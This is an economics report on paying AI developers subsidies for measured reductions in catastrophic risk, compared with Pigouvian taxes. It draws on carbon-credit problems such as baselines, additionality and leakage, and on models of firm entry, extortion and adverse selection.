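# Pigouvian subsidies for measured reductions in catastrophic AI risk

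## From charging for risk to paying for its removal

A Pigouvian subsidy is a payment equal to the benefit that one more unit of an activity gives to other people. It is named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued a century ago that governments could tax activities that harm bystanders and subsidize those that help them. Applied to artificial intelligence, the idea is that a developer should receive money in proportion to the catastrophic risk its work removes, just as a developer whose work adds to that risk should pay. Catastrophic AI risk means the probability that AI causes mass death, human extinction or harm of similar scale within a stated period. No government appears to run such a subsidy, so the evidence comes from economic theory and from schemes that pay for other kinds of avoided harm, mainly carbon credits.

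A developer might earn the payment in three ways. It could do safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend and to detect when they don't. It could build defensive tools that make attacks or accidents less likely or less harmful, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws. Or it could slow its rivals, for instance through an agreement among several companies to delay their most dangerous systems. Slowing rivals differs from the other two because much of the change in behaviour happens at companies other than the one being paid.

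### Charges and subsidies

An externality is an effect on outsiders that the price of a product leaves out. Pollution is the standard example. A factory owner counts fuel and wages but not the neighbours' medical bills, and so makes more smoke than would be worthwhile if the owner bore every cost. A Pigouvian charge makes the owner bear the missing cost through a tax equal to the harm that one more unit does to others. A flu vaccination, by contrast, benefits outsiders by protecting the people its recipient would have infected, and a subsidy can pay for that benefit. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, treats the subsidy as following from the same logic as the tax, with the government paying the amount by which others benefit.

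In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou wrote of "bounties and taxes". He argued for taxing alcohol because drinking makes extra spending on police and prisons necessary. He also listed services that markets reward too little, including a lighthouse whose light reaches ships that pay no toll, fundamental scientific research, which he considered the most important, and spending to prevent smoke from factory chimneys. The smoke example is closer to the subject of this report because the service consists of reducing a harm. Anyone who accepts the case for charging for soot has some reason to consider paying to prevent it.

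Let *p* be the price of one unit of harm and *E* the harm that an inspector measures. A charge comes to *p* × *E*. A subsidy for reductions comes to *p* × (*B* − *E*), where *B* is the baseline, the estimated level of harm without the payment. One unit less harm is worth *p* to the firm either way. But the subsidy also depends on *B*, which an inspector can't measure because it describes what would have happened otherwise.

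The people at risk might be able to pay the developer themselves. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that private bargains can sometimes deal with externalities. Helbling gives the example of a landlord who pays a polluter to cut back and recovers the money through higher rents. Such bargains need clear property rights, easy negotiation and no hidden information, and they are unlikely to work when nobody can verify the polluter's promised precautions. Catastrophic AI risk meets all of these conditions poorly. A lower chance of extinction is also a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Few people would therefore volunteer the money. A government can solve that part of the problem by paying on everyone's behalf, but it still won't know what the developer would have done without the payment.

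### How a carbon credit works

Carbon markets have dealt with this question for decades. A carbon credit is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, kept out of or removed from the atmosphere. The Government of Canada's *The Essentials* (2023) describes Canada's system, in which a project owner volunteers to cut emissions under a written protocol and an independent third party verifies the calculated reduction.

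Suppose a forest owner expects logging to release 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the next ten years. The owner joins a crediting scheme and logs less, and measured emissions over that period are 4,000 tonnes. The owner can sell 6,000 credits, one for each tonne by which emissions fell below the 10,000-tonne baseline. Offset Guide, an online guide to carbon credits, defines the baseline scenario as what would happen without the expected revenue from selling credits. The baseline is therefore a prediction of how the owner, and anyone else the project affects, would have behaved without that revenue.

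Now suppose the owner never meant to log more than 4,000 tonnes' worth, because the rest of the trees stand on a slope too steep for machinery. Then the 6,000 credits lack additionality, the property of a reduction that would not have happened without the payment. A smaller error is more plausible. If the owner would have released 7,000 tonnes without the payment, the true reduction is 3,000 tonnes and half the credits represent no reduction. Both cases are over-crediting, which means the scheme pays for more reduction than occurred.

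Even with a correct baseline, harm can move outside the scheme, which is called leakage. For example, the sawmill that used to buy the owner's logs may turn to a forest in the next valley. CCQI's *Methodology for assessing the quality of carbon credits* describes leakage as a change attributable to the activity that occurs "outside the boundary of that activity". Another problem is permanence, which is whether a reduction lasts after somebody has paid for it. The trees may burn in year twelve, for instance. The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project's criteria for the University of California's purchases include the risk of release over forty years.

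All of this has counterparts in AI. A company may claim payment for a safety team it would have hired anyway, which is a failure of additionality. It may pause a project and lose its researchers to a competitor that continues the work, which is leakage. A safeguard may work only until attackers learn to get around it, in which case the reduction in risk is not permanent.

Pigou discussed a similar problem long before carbon markets existed. Irish courts revised farm rents, very often based on how much the farm was producing in the fifteenth year, so a tenant could gain by letting the land run down before the revision. In one case, two brothers had split a farm into shares of equal value, and the good farmer got a rent reduction of 7.5% while the bad one got 17.5%. A developer whose subsidy depended on how dangerous its plans looked beforehand would have a similar reason to make them look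 dangerous, or to make plans that actually were dangerous.

The harm from a false credit depends on how the buyer uses it. If a government buys the forest owner's 6,000 credits and only 3,000 tonnes of the reduction are real, it has wasted half its money, but emissions still fall by 3,000 tonnes. An airline might instead buy the credits as offsets. An offset is a credit for a reduction in one place that permits its buyer to cause equal harm in another, so the airline emits 6,000 tonnes that it would otherwise have cut, and total emissions rise by 3,000 tonnes. Offset Guide likewise states that buying credits without additionality in place of cutting one's own emissions makes climate change worse. Its glossary has a separate term, "mitigation contribution", for credits that a buyer retires without claiming to have compensated for anything.

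The distinction matters more for catastrophic risk. A plain subsidy for useless safety research wastes only money, provided the money doesn't end up funding more dangerous work. But if the same research earns a developer permission to train a riskier system, the public takes on more risk without getting any reduction in return.

### What a basis point of risk is worth

Paying by the unit requires a unit and a price. A convenient unit is the basis point of risk, or one chance in ten thousand. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) bases the value of avoiding risk on the roughly $10 million per life that American agencies use to judge safety policies. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Avoiding a basis point is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for 340 million Americans.

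That figure excludes people in other countries and people not yet born. Including either group would raise it, perhaps by a great deal. The figure is also for a catastrophe that kills the whole population. A one-basis-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population would be worth a tenth as much.

Jones estimated how much a country should spend on lowering the risk. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19, when they faced a mortality risk of around 0.3%. Jones's baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years, and that spending can remove at most half of it. The best level of spending in that case is 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, and the best level averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or spending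 did little to reduce it.

How well spending works may matter more than these results suggest. Jones's slides for an August 2025 talk estimate that spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 a person, lowers the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $1,000 per basis point, that reduction is worth only $25,000 a person, so the spending doesn't pay for itself. Yet the optimum in the model is to spend 15.8% a year for a decade. The conflict seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, where spending is a share of ten years' income but the value of a life is a multiple of one year's consumption. If both are measured over ten years and future generations are given no weight, the baseline optimum falls to zero, so the 15.8% figure deserves caution.

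The price of a basis point of risk doesn't depend on the model, and it allows a simpler test. In the slides, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. At $340 billion per basis point, a programme of that size breaks even if it removes about 0.3 basis points. That is a modest requirement if the spending has much effect, but a subsidy would also need a way to tell whether a programme had met it.

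### Where the AI proposal came from

The best-known version of the idea is a charge proposed by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. He argued that developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance". Ordinary liability insurance pays out after the damage, which is useless if everyone is dead, and an insurer could sell such a policy for almost nothing, knowing that no one would collect. Soares therefore wanted developers to pay in advance, directly to every person whose life they put at risk, with premiums that depend on how recklessly they behave. A developer that became safer would pay less, so the charge already rewards reducing risk. But the reward stops when the premium reaches zero, and a company that lowers risks other people create would get nothing.

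Soares suggested large real-money prediction markets as one way for society to notice the risk, but conceded that there were big questions about how to assess it. Soares presented the scheme as what a sane world would do and did not expect any country to adopt it. For the actual world, Soares favoured an internationally coordinated shutdown of AI development.

An early post on an online forum took the opposite approach and calculated the cost of offsetting the risk. It started from a 2017 estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that $10 million of extra funding could solve 1% of the existential risk from AI, and scaled this up to $1 billion for the whole problem. The post divided that sum among 20,000 AI researchers and arrived at an "AI offset" of $45,000 per researcher per year (plain division gives $50,000). If safety researchers cost $100,000 a year, a company could instead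 hire one for every two people working on making AI more capable.

Linear scaling is hard to defend, since the last percent of a problem rarely costs the same to solve as the first, but the comparison with Jones's figures is still useful. If the total risk is 1%, then removing 1% of it is a reduction of one basis point, which would cost $10 million by the forum post's estimate and be worth $340 billion at Jones's value of life. A government that paid the full $340 billion would hand out enormous profits, and even a small error in a baseline would be worth a great deal of money to whoever benefited from it.

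By 2026 taxing AI had become an ordinary political subject in the United States, mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax based on company stock. Senator Mark Kelly proposed that technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. None of these measures sets a price on a unit of catastrophic risk.

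Faivre and Cen count catastrophic risk among AI's externalities, since companies collect the gains from frontier development while the danger falls on everyone. But they regard its probability and expected harm as inherently speculative. To address the dangers of very large models, they consider taxing unusually high profits. This would raise money from the biggest developers without rewarding any of them for being safer. They also suggest lower taxes for firms whose systems do well on public safety benchmarks, which is closer to a subsidy, though a firm might do well on the benchmarks while changing little about the underlying risk. They recommend no single design. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. Others have proposed tax credits for companies that do such research.

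## Economic theory: when a subsidy works like a tax and when it does not

The choice between charging AI developers for risk and paying them to reduce it involves a great deal of money, at $340 billion per basis point. Yet in the simplest economic model, a developer takes the same precautions either way. The model assumes that no developer enters or leaves the industry, that nobody can manipulate the baseline, that raising public money has no side effects and that the payment can become negative. Subsidies cause problems when these assumptions fail.

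### The same incentive at the margin

Let *t* be the price of one unit of risk, *r* the number of units a developer causes and *b* its baseline. The developer's profit before any tax or subsidy, π(*r*), depends on *r* because precautions cost money. After the tax, the developer keeps

π(*r*) − *t* × *r*

With the subsidy, it keeps

π(*r*) + *t* × (*b* − *r*) = π(*r*) − *t* × *r* + *t* × *b*

The subsidy formula is the tax formula plus *t* × *b*, a lump sum that does not depend on what the developer does about its risk. So the same level of risk maximizes the developer's profit under both.

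Suppose a developer is either taxed 10 for each unit of risk it creates or paid 10 for each unit it removes. A precaution that removes one unit and costs 6 leaves the developer 4 better off under either policy, and the developer would turn down the same precaution if it cost 12. Galle (2012), in *The Tragedy of the Carrots*, illustrates this with a cigarette. Whether the government charges a dollar for smoking it or pays a dollar for throwing it away, smoking leaves you a dollar worse off than not smoking.

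A government could combine a tax and a subsidy, for example by charging 4 per unit of risk and paying 6 per unit below the baseline. The developer would then keep π(*r*) − 10 × *r* + 6 × *b*, and its incentive would again be 10 per unit. As long as no firm enters or leaves, any mix is efficient if its two rates add up to the marginal damage, the harm that one more unit does to others. *Taxes and subsidies in a polluting and politically powerful industry* (Finkelshtain and Kislev, 2004) proves this for a pure tax and a pure subsidy, showing that the best rate for either equals marginal damage when there is a fixed number of identical firms.

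A tax and a subsidy differ in who ends up with the money. In *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies*, Fullerton (2001) analyzes a competitive industry in which pollution victims gain equally from either policy and customers pay the same higher price. Under the tax, firms make no extra profit and the government collects revenue. Under the subsidy, existing firms receive both the government's payments and the benefit of the higher price. Fullerton points out that antitrust law normally forbids firms to cut production together to raise prices, whereas the subsidy pays them to do it. A subsidy open only to today's leading AI developers could have the same effect if it led all of them to release less.

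### Entry and exit

The lump sum doesn't affect how careful a developer is, but it can determine whether the developer is in business. Economists were slow to notice this. Medema (2014) recounts in *The World(s) in the Model(s)* that early work treated the choice between charges and payments as a matter of fairness. In 1966 David Bramhall and Edwin Mills replied that payments would raise profits and so attract new firms, while charges would drive firms out.

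Suppose a developer earns a private profit of 30 and still causes 5 units of risk after taking every worthwhile precaution. The price is 10 per unit of risk, and the developer's baseline is 8 units. The risk does 50 of harm, so the developer's net value to society is 30 − 50 = −20.

| | No policy | Tax | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private profit | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tax or subsidy | 0 | −50 | +30 |
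| What the developer keeps if it operates | 30 | −20 | 60 |
| Does it operate? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Net value to society | −20 | 0 | −20 |

The tax closes a business that does more harm than good. The subsidy doubles its income.

A company that would lose 20 by opening would stay out even without a tax. But if it can obtain the same baseline of 8 and would cause 5 units of risk, it can collect 30 for a recorded reduction of 3 units and finish 10 ahead. Society loses the 20 and suffers another 50 of harm from the 5 units of risk the scheme has added.

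A subsidy for cutting pollution can increase the total pollution from an industry. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, concluded that in the long run a subsidy leads to more firms and more output than a tax does, and plausibly to more pollution than no policy. Kohn, in *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, explains why with a simple case in which every unit of output causes the same amount of pollution, so a firm can pollute less only by producing less. Each firm cuts its output to collect the subsidy, and its profits rise. New firms then enter until competition has removed the extra profit. The product's price must by then be lower than it was originally, because at a higher price a firm could profit by refusing the subsidy and expanding. Customers buy more at the lower price. Each firm pollutes less than before, but there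 are so many more firms that total pollution rises.

Total pollution can also fall under a subsidy. Kohn describes models in which firms pollute less per unit as they shrink, or in which new entrants bid up the pay of scarce managers until entry stops. In Kohn's own model, firms can install equipment to clean up their pollution, and this too can reduce the total. AI may be closer to these cases than to the simple one. A new company can't easily train a leading model without scarce chips and researchers, and a safety measure doesn't always require a developer to build less. Still, the subsidy would keep existing developers in business even where their work did more harm than good, as in the table.

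One remedy is to give new companies a baseline of zero. Under the formula, the entrant then owes 50 instead of receiving 30, so it stays out. But the government would tax new developers while subsidizing their established competitors, including any that are more dangerous.

Another remedy is to keep paying a developer after it closes. A closed developer causes no risk, so the formula gives it 10 × 8 = 80. That is more than the 60 it would keep by operating, so it closes, as it would under the tax. To correct the incentive to enter as well, the government would have to offer 80 to companies that never opened. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who raised the entry problem in 1965, concluded in 1968 that further bargaining would solve it. For a government, further bargaining would mean paying everyone who might plausibly have started a dangerous AI company, and many more people would fit that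 description once the payments began.

Taxes can also lead to the wrong number of firms. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, shows that a tax on pollution produces the right number when each firm is small, but a large firm can owe more than the harm it does. Suppose a firm's first unit of pollution does 2 of harm, the second 4, and so on up to 10 for the fifth. The total harm is 30, but a tax at the marginal rate of 10 collects 50. A firm with a profit of 40 before tax could then close, even though its profit exceeds the harm it does. This problem arises when each extra unit does more harm than the one before. An extra basis point of extinction risk adds about the same number of expected deaths whether the total is 5 or 50, so the problem should be small for AI even though the industry has only a few large developers.

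### Raising risk in order to be paid for lowering it

In nineteenth-century Chicago, some people bought vacant lots in residential neighbourhoods, threatened to build stables on them and waited for the neighbours to buy them out. The courts helped them by refusing to decide whether a stable was a nuisance until it was operating. In *Strategic Spillovers*, Kelly uses the stables to introduce the general problem that people may do harm, or threaten to, because somebody will pay them to stop.

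In Kelly's example, Owner Z could open a stable that would earn 8, cost 10 to run and do 5 of harm to the neighbours. Z would normally not open it. But if the government pays 5 for removing the harm, Z can open the stable at a loss of 2, close it again and come out 3 ahead. Z can also profit just by threatening to open it. If the neighbours would pay 4 to prevent the stable, Z can spend 1 on equipment to convince them that the plan is serious, and keep 3.

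Ronald Coase recognised the difficulty in the 1960 article that made the case for private bargains. A rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops might enlarge the herd to get a bigger payment for reducing it. Coase dismissed such manoeuvres as preliminaries that would not change the final outcome. Stanislaw Wellisz objected in 1964 that they made extortion possible, and Medema describes a large literature on the question in the 1970s. Coase's position is easier to accept if the rancher never adds the extra cattle. Adding them, or spending money to make the threat convincing, uses up resources without producing anything.

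Kelly finds that taxes avoid the problem. A tax of 5 gives Owner Z another reason not to open, while owners whose stables are worth having can pay it and stay open. Kelly's example has three such owners, each with a benefit of 17 and a cost of 10. After subtracting the harm of 5, each adds 2 to social welfare, for a total of 6. A ban on stables would stop Z but also lose the 6, so the tax is better unless it is expensive to run. An administrative cost of 2 per stable would eliminate its advantage. Administrative costs are a weaker argument against a tax in AI, where there are only a handful of leading developers and so much is at stake in each.

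An AI company could copy Owner Z by announcing a system with few safeguards and then accepting money to cancel it. Buying many chips would make the threat credible, and the threat might cost the company very little because it could use the chips for something else. The company could also hold back a safety tool that it would otherwise have published. Kelly notes that people can withhold benefits for payment much as they threaten harm.

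But a company that openly demanded money not to endanger the public would damage its reputation, and might provoke a law that left it worse off. Kelly thinks reputation and social norms already prevent a good deal of extortion. They are less likely to stop a company from quietly planning a slightly riskier system than it wants in order to collect a larger subsidy, because officials can't see its true intentions, just as the neighbours in Chicago didn't know that Z's stable would lose money. Refrigerant factories that earned carbon credits for destroying a waste gas had a similar incentive to produce more of it.

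### Raising the money

At the price derived from Jones's figures, $340 billion per basis point, the government would pay the developer in the table $1.02 trillion, or about 3.4% of American GDP, for removing 3 basis points. A tax on the remaining 5 basis points would instead raise $1.7 trillion, if the developer could pay it and stayed open. The government would therefore be $2.72 trillion better off with the tax than with the subsidy. This gap is the lump sum *t* × *b*, or 8 basis points at $340 billion each.

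Most of a subsidy is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, which uses up no resources. But raising the money does some damage, because taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing. Fullerton leaves this damage out by assuming lump-sum taxes, which take a fixed amount from everyone and so don't change anyone's behaviour. Governments rarely have such taxes. *Environmental Policy Making in a Second-Best Setting* describes research showing that one can't properly judge many environmental reforms without accounting for existing taxes. A Pigouvian tax instead raises revenue, which allows the government to cut other taxes.

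Suppose, for illustration, that raising each dollar of revenue does 30 cents of damage to the economy. The $1.02 trillion payment then costs the public about $306 billion on top of the transfer. That may be acceptable if all 3 basis points of risk reduction are real, because they are worth $1.02 trillion. If only 1 is real, the benefit is $340 billion, which leaves about $34 billion before counting the cost of the precautions. More generally, if a share *s* of the paid-for reductions is real and each dollar raised does *m* dollars of damage, the subsidy can be worthwhile only if *s* is larger than *m*.

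A government needn't pay the full value of a basis point. At $1 billion per basis point, the same 3 basis points would cost $3 billion, and companies would still profit from any precaution that cost them less than the subsidy. The subsidy wouldn't cover more expensive precautions, some of which would be well worth their cost. But a lower price also reduces the gain from claiming a false baseline or entering the industry just to collect the subsidy. In the earlier example, the company that would lose 20 by opening could collect only 3 if the price were 1 instead of 10, so it would stay out.

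The government could also lower the baseline. If it knew that the developer would reach 5 units, it could set the baseline at 5.1 and pay for only a tenth of a unit, while keeping the marginal incentive at 10. But it doesn't know this, and a developer whose baseline is too low will opt out of a voluntary scheme.

A third possibility is to collect the money from developers first. *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) argues for combining a presumptive tax with a subsidy, like a refundable bottle deposit. An AI developer might pay 80 in advance, as though it caused 8 units of risk, and get 10 back for each unit its measured risk fell below 8. At 5 units, it would get back 30 and pay 50 overall, the same as under the simple tax. Taxpayers would owe nothing, and a company couldn't profit by entering just for the refund. Fullerton and Wolverton suggest that this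 may be easier to enforce than a pure tax, because the firm has to come forward to get its money back. For AI, it would also put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about its own systems.

### Payments that cannot fall below zero

The subsidy formula becomes a charge when *r* is greater than *b*. A voluntary scheme can't collect that charge, because the developer will decline to take part. So the scheme pays *t* × (*b* − *r*) or zero, whichever is larger.

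A subsidy that pays for reductions in risk but charges nothing for increases rewards gambles. Suppose a project is equally likely to remove 2 units of risk or add 3, so on average it adds half a unit. At the price of 10 per unit used above, the developer would receive 20 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, for an expected payment of 10. If the developer were also charged for adding risk, the expected payment would be −5, and the developer would not pursue the project.

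Whether a developer takes the gamble depends on how far its risk already is below its baseline. With a baseline of 8 and a current risk of 5, it receives 30. Success would raise that to 50 and failure would reduce it to zero, so the gamble lowers its expected payment from 30 to 25. A developer with the same baseline and a current risk of 8 receives nothing, so it loses nothing if the gamble fails. If its risk is 10, removing one unit earns it nothing, because its risk would still be above the baseline. The floor therefore weakens the incentive most for developers whose risk is furthest above their baselines.

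The closest real proposal is an impact market, a way of funding charities that Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares to venture capital. A founder sells shares in a planned project to investors. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder later buys its impact and the investors make a profit. Investors therefore have a reason to find good projects early, and the funder pays only for those that worked.

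But investors' payouts never fall below zero. As *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out, shares in a project that ended in disaster are worth the same as shares in one that did nothing. Shares can therefore be valuable even when everyone expects the project to do harm on average. The post's examples are dangerous experiments in machine learning or virology, and projects that intensify competition among AI laboratories. A commenter on the post explains why betting against such shares wouldn't help. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of a result worth $1 million, its shares are worth $100,000, and anyone who sells them short at a lower price should expect to lose money.

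Funders could instead reward projects according to what a sensible person would have expected at the start. The post doubts that this would work, because some funders will follow the simpler rule of buying whatever turned out well, and a single careless buyer is enough to support the price. Careful buyers are also prone to hindsight bias, since a gamble that succeeded looks wiser afterwards. A government subsidy with one buyer would avoid the first problem, but its officials would be as prone to hindsight bias as anyone else.

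The organisers of Impact Markets, who were already running a small marketplace, replied that prize contests have the same flaw and don't routinely cause catastrophes. They also said they could remove a dangerous project or shut the marketplace down. Their answer is reasonable for a small contest on an online forum, but less reassuring when the prize is worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the failures include irreversible catastrophes.

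Other replies suggested compulsory insurance against the damage, or collateral that participants would lose if their project did harm. In the example above, collateral of 20 would just cancel the expected reward, and 30 would make the developer bear the full expected harm. At $340 billion per unit, those amounts are $680 billion and $1.02 trillion, which few companies could put up. The scheme would also need to estimate the added risk and take the money before a catastrophe, because there might be no government left to take it afterward. Ordinary liability insurance fails against extinction for the same reason.

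### The case for subsidies

Companies fight taxes and welcome subsidies, so a subsidy may do more good than a tax that never passes. Oates and Baumol, who preferred taxes in principle, accepted that a slightly worse policy can be the better choice if legislators will pass it easily and the alternative would need a long and costly campaign. *The Law and Economics of Subsidies* (Driesen and Popp, 2025) similarly argues that in American climate policy, subsidies cost governments money and are generally less efficient than a broad carbon price, but might bring about an economic transformation that carbon pricing was unlikely to achieve. The climate economist Wagner argues that governments should offer incentives before they impose penalties. The Interfluidity blog post *Taxes vs subsidies, flows net and gross* adds that a government could fund a subsidy with broad taxes, which would match the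 fiscal effect of a Pigouvian tax without singling anyone out for punishment.

Galle answers that giving in on these grounds resembles paying a blackmailer. If companies learn that blocking a tax leads to a subsidy, they have a reason to block the next tax, and to make their activity more harmful or withhold more benefits beforehand to get a larger subsidy. Lobbying also continues once a policy exists. In Finkelshtain and Kislev's model, political pressure pushes a tax below marginal damage and a subsidy above it. The overgenerous subsidy reduces pollution too much when the number of firms is fixed, but raises it above the level with no policy once new firms can enter. The political argument is therefore strongest for a subsidy with a modest price and a fixed end date, or for one with a credible plan to introduce a tax later.

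Subsidies also have an advantage when a company can't pay for the harm it might do. A developer with $100 billion in assets could pay for less than a third of a basis point of risk at Jones's price. If the government collects the tax in advance, a developer that can't afford it can't go ahead, which may be the right outcome. If the bill comes later, the developer loses everything it owns whether it has added 1 basis point or 5, so it has no financial reason to avoid the other 4. A subsidy pays the same amount for each unit of risk removed, however poor the company is, up to the limit of the government's budget.

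The best argument for subsidies is that they can reward a company for benefits to other people that a tax on its own risk would not. Suppose a developer causes 5 units of risk, taxed at 10 each, and could spend 15 on a security tool that would remove 4 units of risk from attacks on everyone else. The tool is worth 40 to the public, but releasing it leaves the developer's tax bill at 50, so the tax gives it no reason to build the tool. Other companies might buy it if it lowered their taxes, but attackers don't pay the tax, and a safety discovery is hard to sell once anyone can copy it. The same problem arises in climate policy, where *Carbon Taxes Alone Aren't Good Climate Policy* argues that governments should tax carbon and also support research, because new technology benefits people who didn't pay for it.

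In principle a tax could deal with this too, and Galle finds a surprisingly good case for using penalties to encourage activities that benefit others. A government could fine each developer 10 for every unit of risk it could have removed elsewhere but didn't. To do so, it would have to know what each company could have invented. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci predict that societies will use rewards more often in complex situations, and they list patents as one application. A patent rewards an inventor without anyone having to decide beforehand who should make the invention.

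Entry is also less of a worry when the subsidy is for defensive tools. The subsidy may attract new companies, but a company that makes only such tools adds no dangerous AI system. More of these companies would be welcome, as long as their tools remove real risk and don't help attackers as much as defenders.

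## Economic theory: setting a baseline when only the developer knows its plans

A developer knows far more than any official about what it would do without a subsidy, because it has its own budgets, training plans and unpublished test results. If joining is voluntary, it can compare the baseline on offer with those plans and join only when the baseline errs in its favour. This is adverse selection, in which the scheme attracts the developers that gain most from errors in their baselines. In *Bigger is Better*, a study of payments for leaving forests standing, van Benthem and Kerr (2011) find that the problem arises when participants can choose whether to join and know their true baselines better than the regulator does. Both conditions would hold for a voluntary AI subsidy.

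### One baseline for three developers

Suppose three developers, Low, Mid and High, would cause 4, 6 and 10 units of risk without a subsidy. Each can cut its risk by 2 units at a total cost of 1, and the government pays 1 for each unit below the baseline. A government that knew everyone's plans would set baselines of 4, 6 and 10, and pay 6 for 6 units of real reduction. A government that can't tell the developers apart has to offer them all the same baseline.

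| Baseline | Low receives | Mid receives | High receives | Total paid | Real reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Stays out | Stays out | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | Stays out | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 | 6 |

With a baseline of 6, Low cuts its risk from 4 to 2 and collects 4, half of it for risk it was never going to cause. Mid collects 2 for a real cut of 2. High, the most dangerous developer, can only cut its risk to 8, which is still above the baseline. It would spend 1 and receive nothing, so it stays out. A baseline of 4 produces no false credits, but Mid stays out too. With a baseline of 10, all three developers take part, and the scheme pays 16 for 6 units of real reduction.

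Setting the baseline at the true average of 6⅔ doesn't help. The government pays 7⅓ for the same 4 units it could have bought for 6, because the average for all three developers is too high for the two that join.

The economist Juan-Pablo Montero worked out the general rule for pollution permits. In Montero (1998), *Optimal Opt-In "Climate" Contracts*, a polluter's gain from joining has two parts. If *p* is the price, *b* the baseline, *u* the unpaid level of risk, and the developer can cut *k* units at a total cost of *c*, the gain is

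*p* × (*b* − *u*) + (*p* × *k* − *c*)

The first bracket is the developer's reward for having a baseline above the risk it would pose without the subsidy, and the second is its profit from actually cutting risk. In the example the second bracket equals 1, so a developer joins if its risk without the subsidy is no more than 1 above the baseline. A developer that would lose money by cutting risk can still join, make no cut, and collect the reward in the first bracket.

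The best baseline depends on how much damage the government does by raising money. Suppose each unit of risk removed is worth 1 to the public, so that each developer's cut produces a net benefit of 1. If raising money did no damage, a baseline of 10 would be best, because all three developers would make the cut and the 16 paid to them would only be a transfer. If each dollar raised does 20 cents of damage, baselines of 4, 6 and 10 give net benefits of 0.6, 0.8 and −0.2, so 6 is best. At 30 cents, the net benefits are 0.4, 0.2 and −1.8, so the strictest baseline, 4, is best.

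If buyers use all the credits as offsets, a baseline of 6 raises total risk by 2 and a baseline of 10 raises it by 10.

Montero also tested the theory on American power stations. From 1995 the government limited sulphur dioxide from the 263 dirtiest large generating units, and owners could volunteer other units in return for tradeable permits. Each unit's allocation was based mostly on its emissions in the late 1980s. Owners entered 182 of the 620 eligible units. In *Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Montero estimates that these units cut emissions by 226,000 tons in 1995 but received 250,000 permits they did not need. A typical unit had a 32% chance of joining, while one with a permit surplus one standard deviation above the mean had an 84% chance.

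The programme also attracted units that could cut emissions cheaply, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Montero calculated a net loss of about $2 million, with a margin of error from a $25 million loss to a $21 million gain. With a higher official estimate of the health damage, the loss is several hundred million dollars.

A baseline can become outdated without anyone lying. Low-sulphur coal from Wyoming spread unexpectedly into new markets, which lowered emissions independently of the programme. The same could happen to a baseline for AI. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI and bear costs when it proves unsafe. The developer can charge them more for a safer model, so it invests in safety without any subsidy. If these customers become more demanding after the government has fixed a baseline, the government will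 pay for precautions that they already wanted.

### Five baselines for one model

The government could set an AI developer's baseline in at least five ways. Suppose a company releases a model that adds 10 basis points of catastrophic risk, the same as its previous model. It had told the government it planned a model that would add 14, and comparable models from other companies add 12. If the company didn't exist, its rivals would add 13 basis points more than they do now, because they would serve its customers with less careful models. These figures are invented, and the table uses a price of $340 billion per basis point.

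| Baseline | Basis points | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Its own past | 10 | Nothing |
| Its declared plan | 14 | Receives $1.36 trillion |
| An industry benchmark | 12 | Receives $680 billion |
| The world without the company | 13 | Receives $1.02 trillion |
| No risky model at all | 0 | Owes $3.4 trillion |

In every row, the model is equally dangerous, and removing one more basis point of risk is worth $340 billion if the baseline stays fixed. The rows differ in which companies would join and in how easily a company could move its own baseline.

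A baseline set from a company's past risk can draw on existing records. But if the baseline is always last year's risk, a lasting reduction earns one payment and then lowers every later baseline. If payments also can't fall below zero, a company at its baseline could raise its risk by 2 units one year at no charge, then return to normal the next year and be paid for a 2-unit reduction. (Research tax credits that use last year's spending as the baseline have a related weakness.) Past risk is also a poor guide when the technology changes quickly. A much more capable model may add more risk than its predecessor even if the company has taken expensive precautions.

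If the baseline is the developer's declared plan, each basis point by which it exaggerates its baseline risk is worth $340 billion. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats this sort of problem as one of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for people with private information. A basic result in that field, the revelation principle, is that if any set of rules can achieve an outcome, so can one under which participants report what they know and have no reason to lie. Paying by declared plan gives developers a reason to lie, and the principle doesn't guarantee that better rules exist.

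An industry benchmark is harder for one company to manipulate, unless that company makes up much of the industry. But it recreates the problem of Low, Mid and High. Companies that were already safer than the benchmark collect money without changing anything, and the most dangerous ones don't take part. Officials would also have to decide which models are comparable, because a company with a weak model could look very safe beside one with a powerful model.

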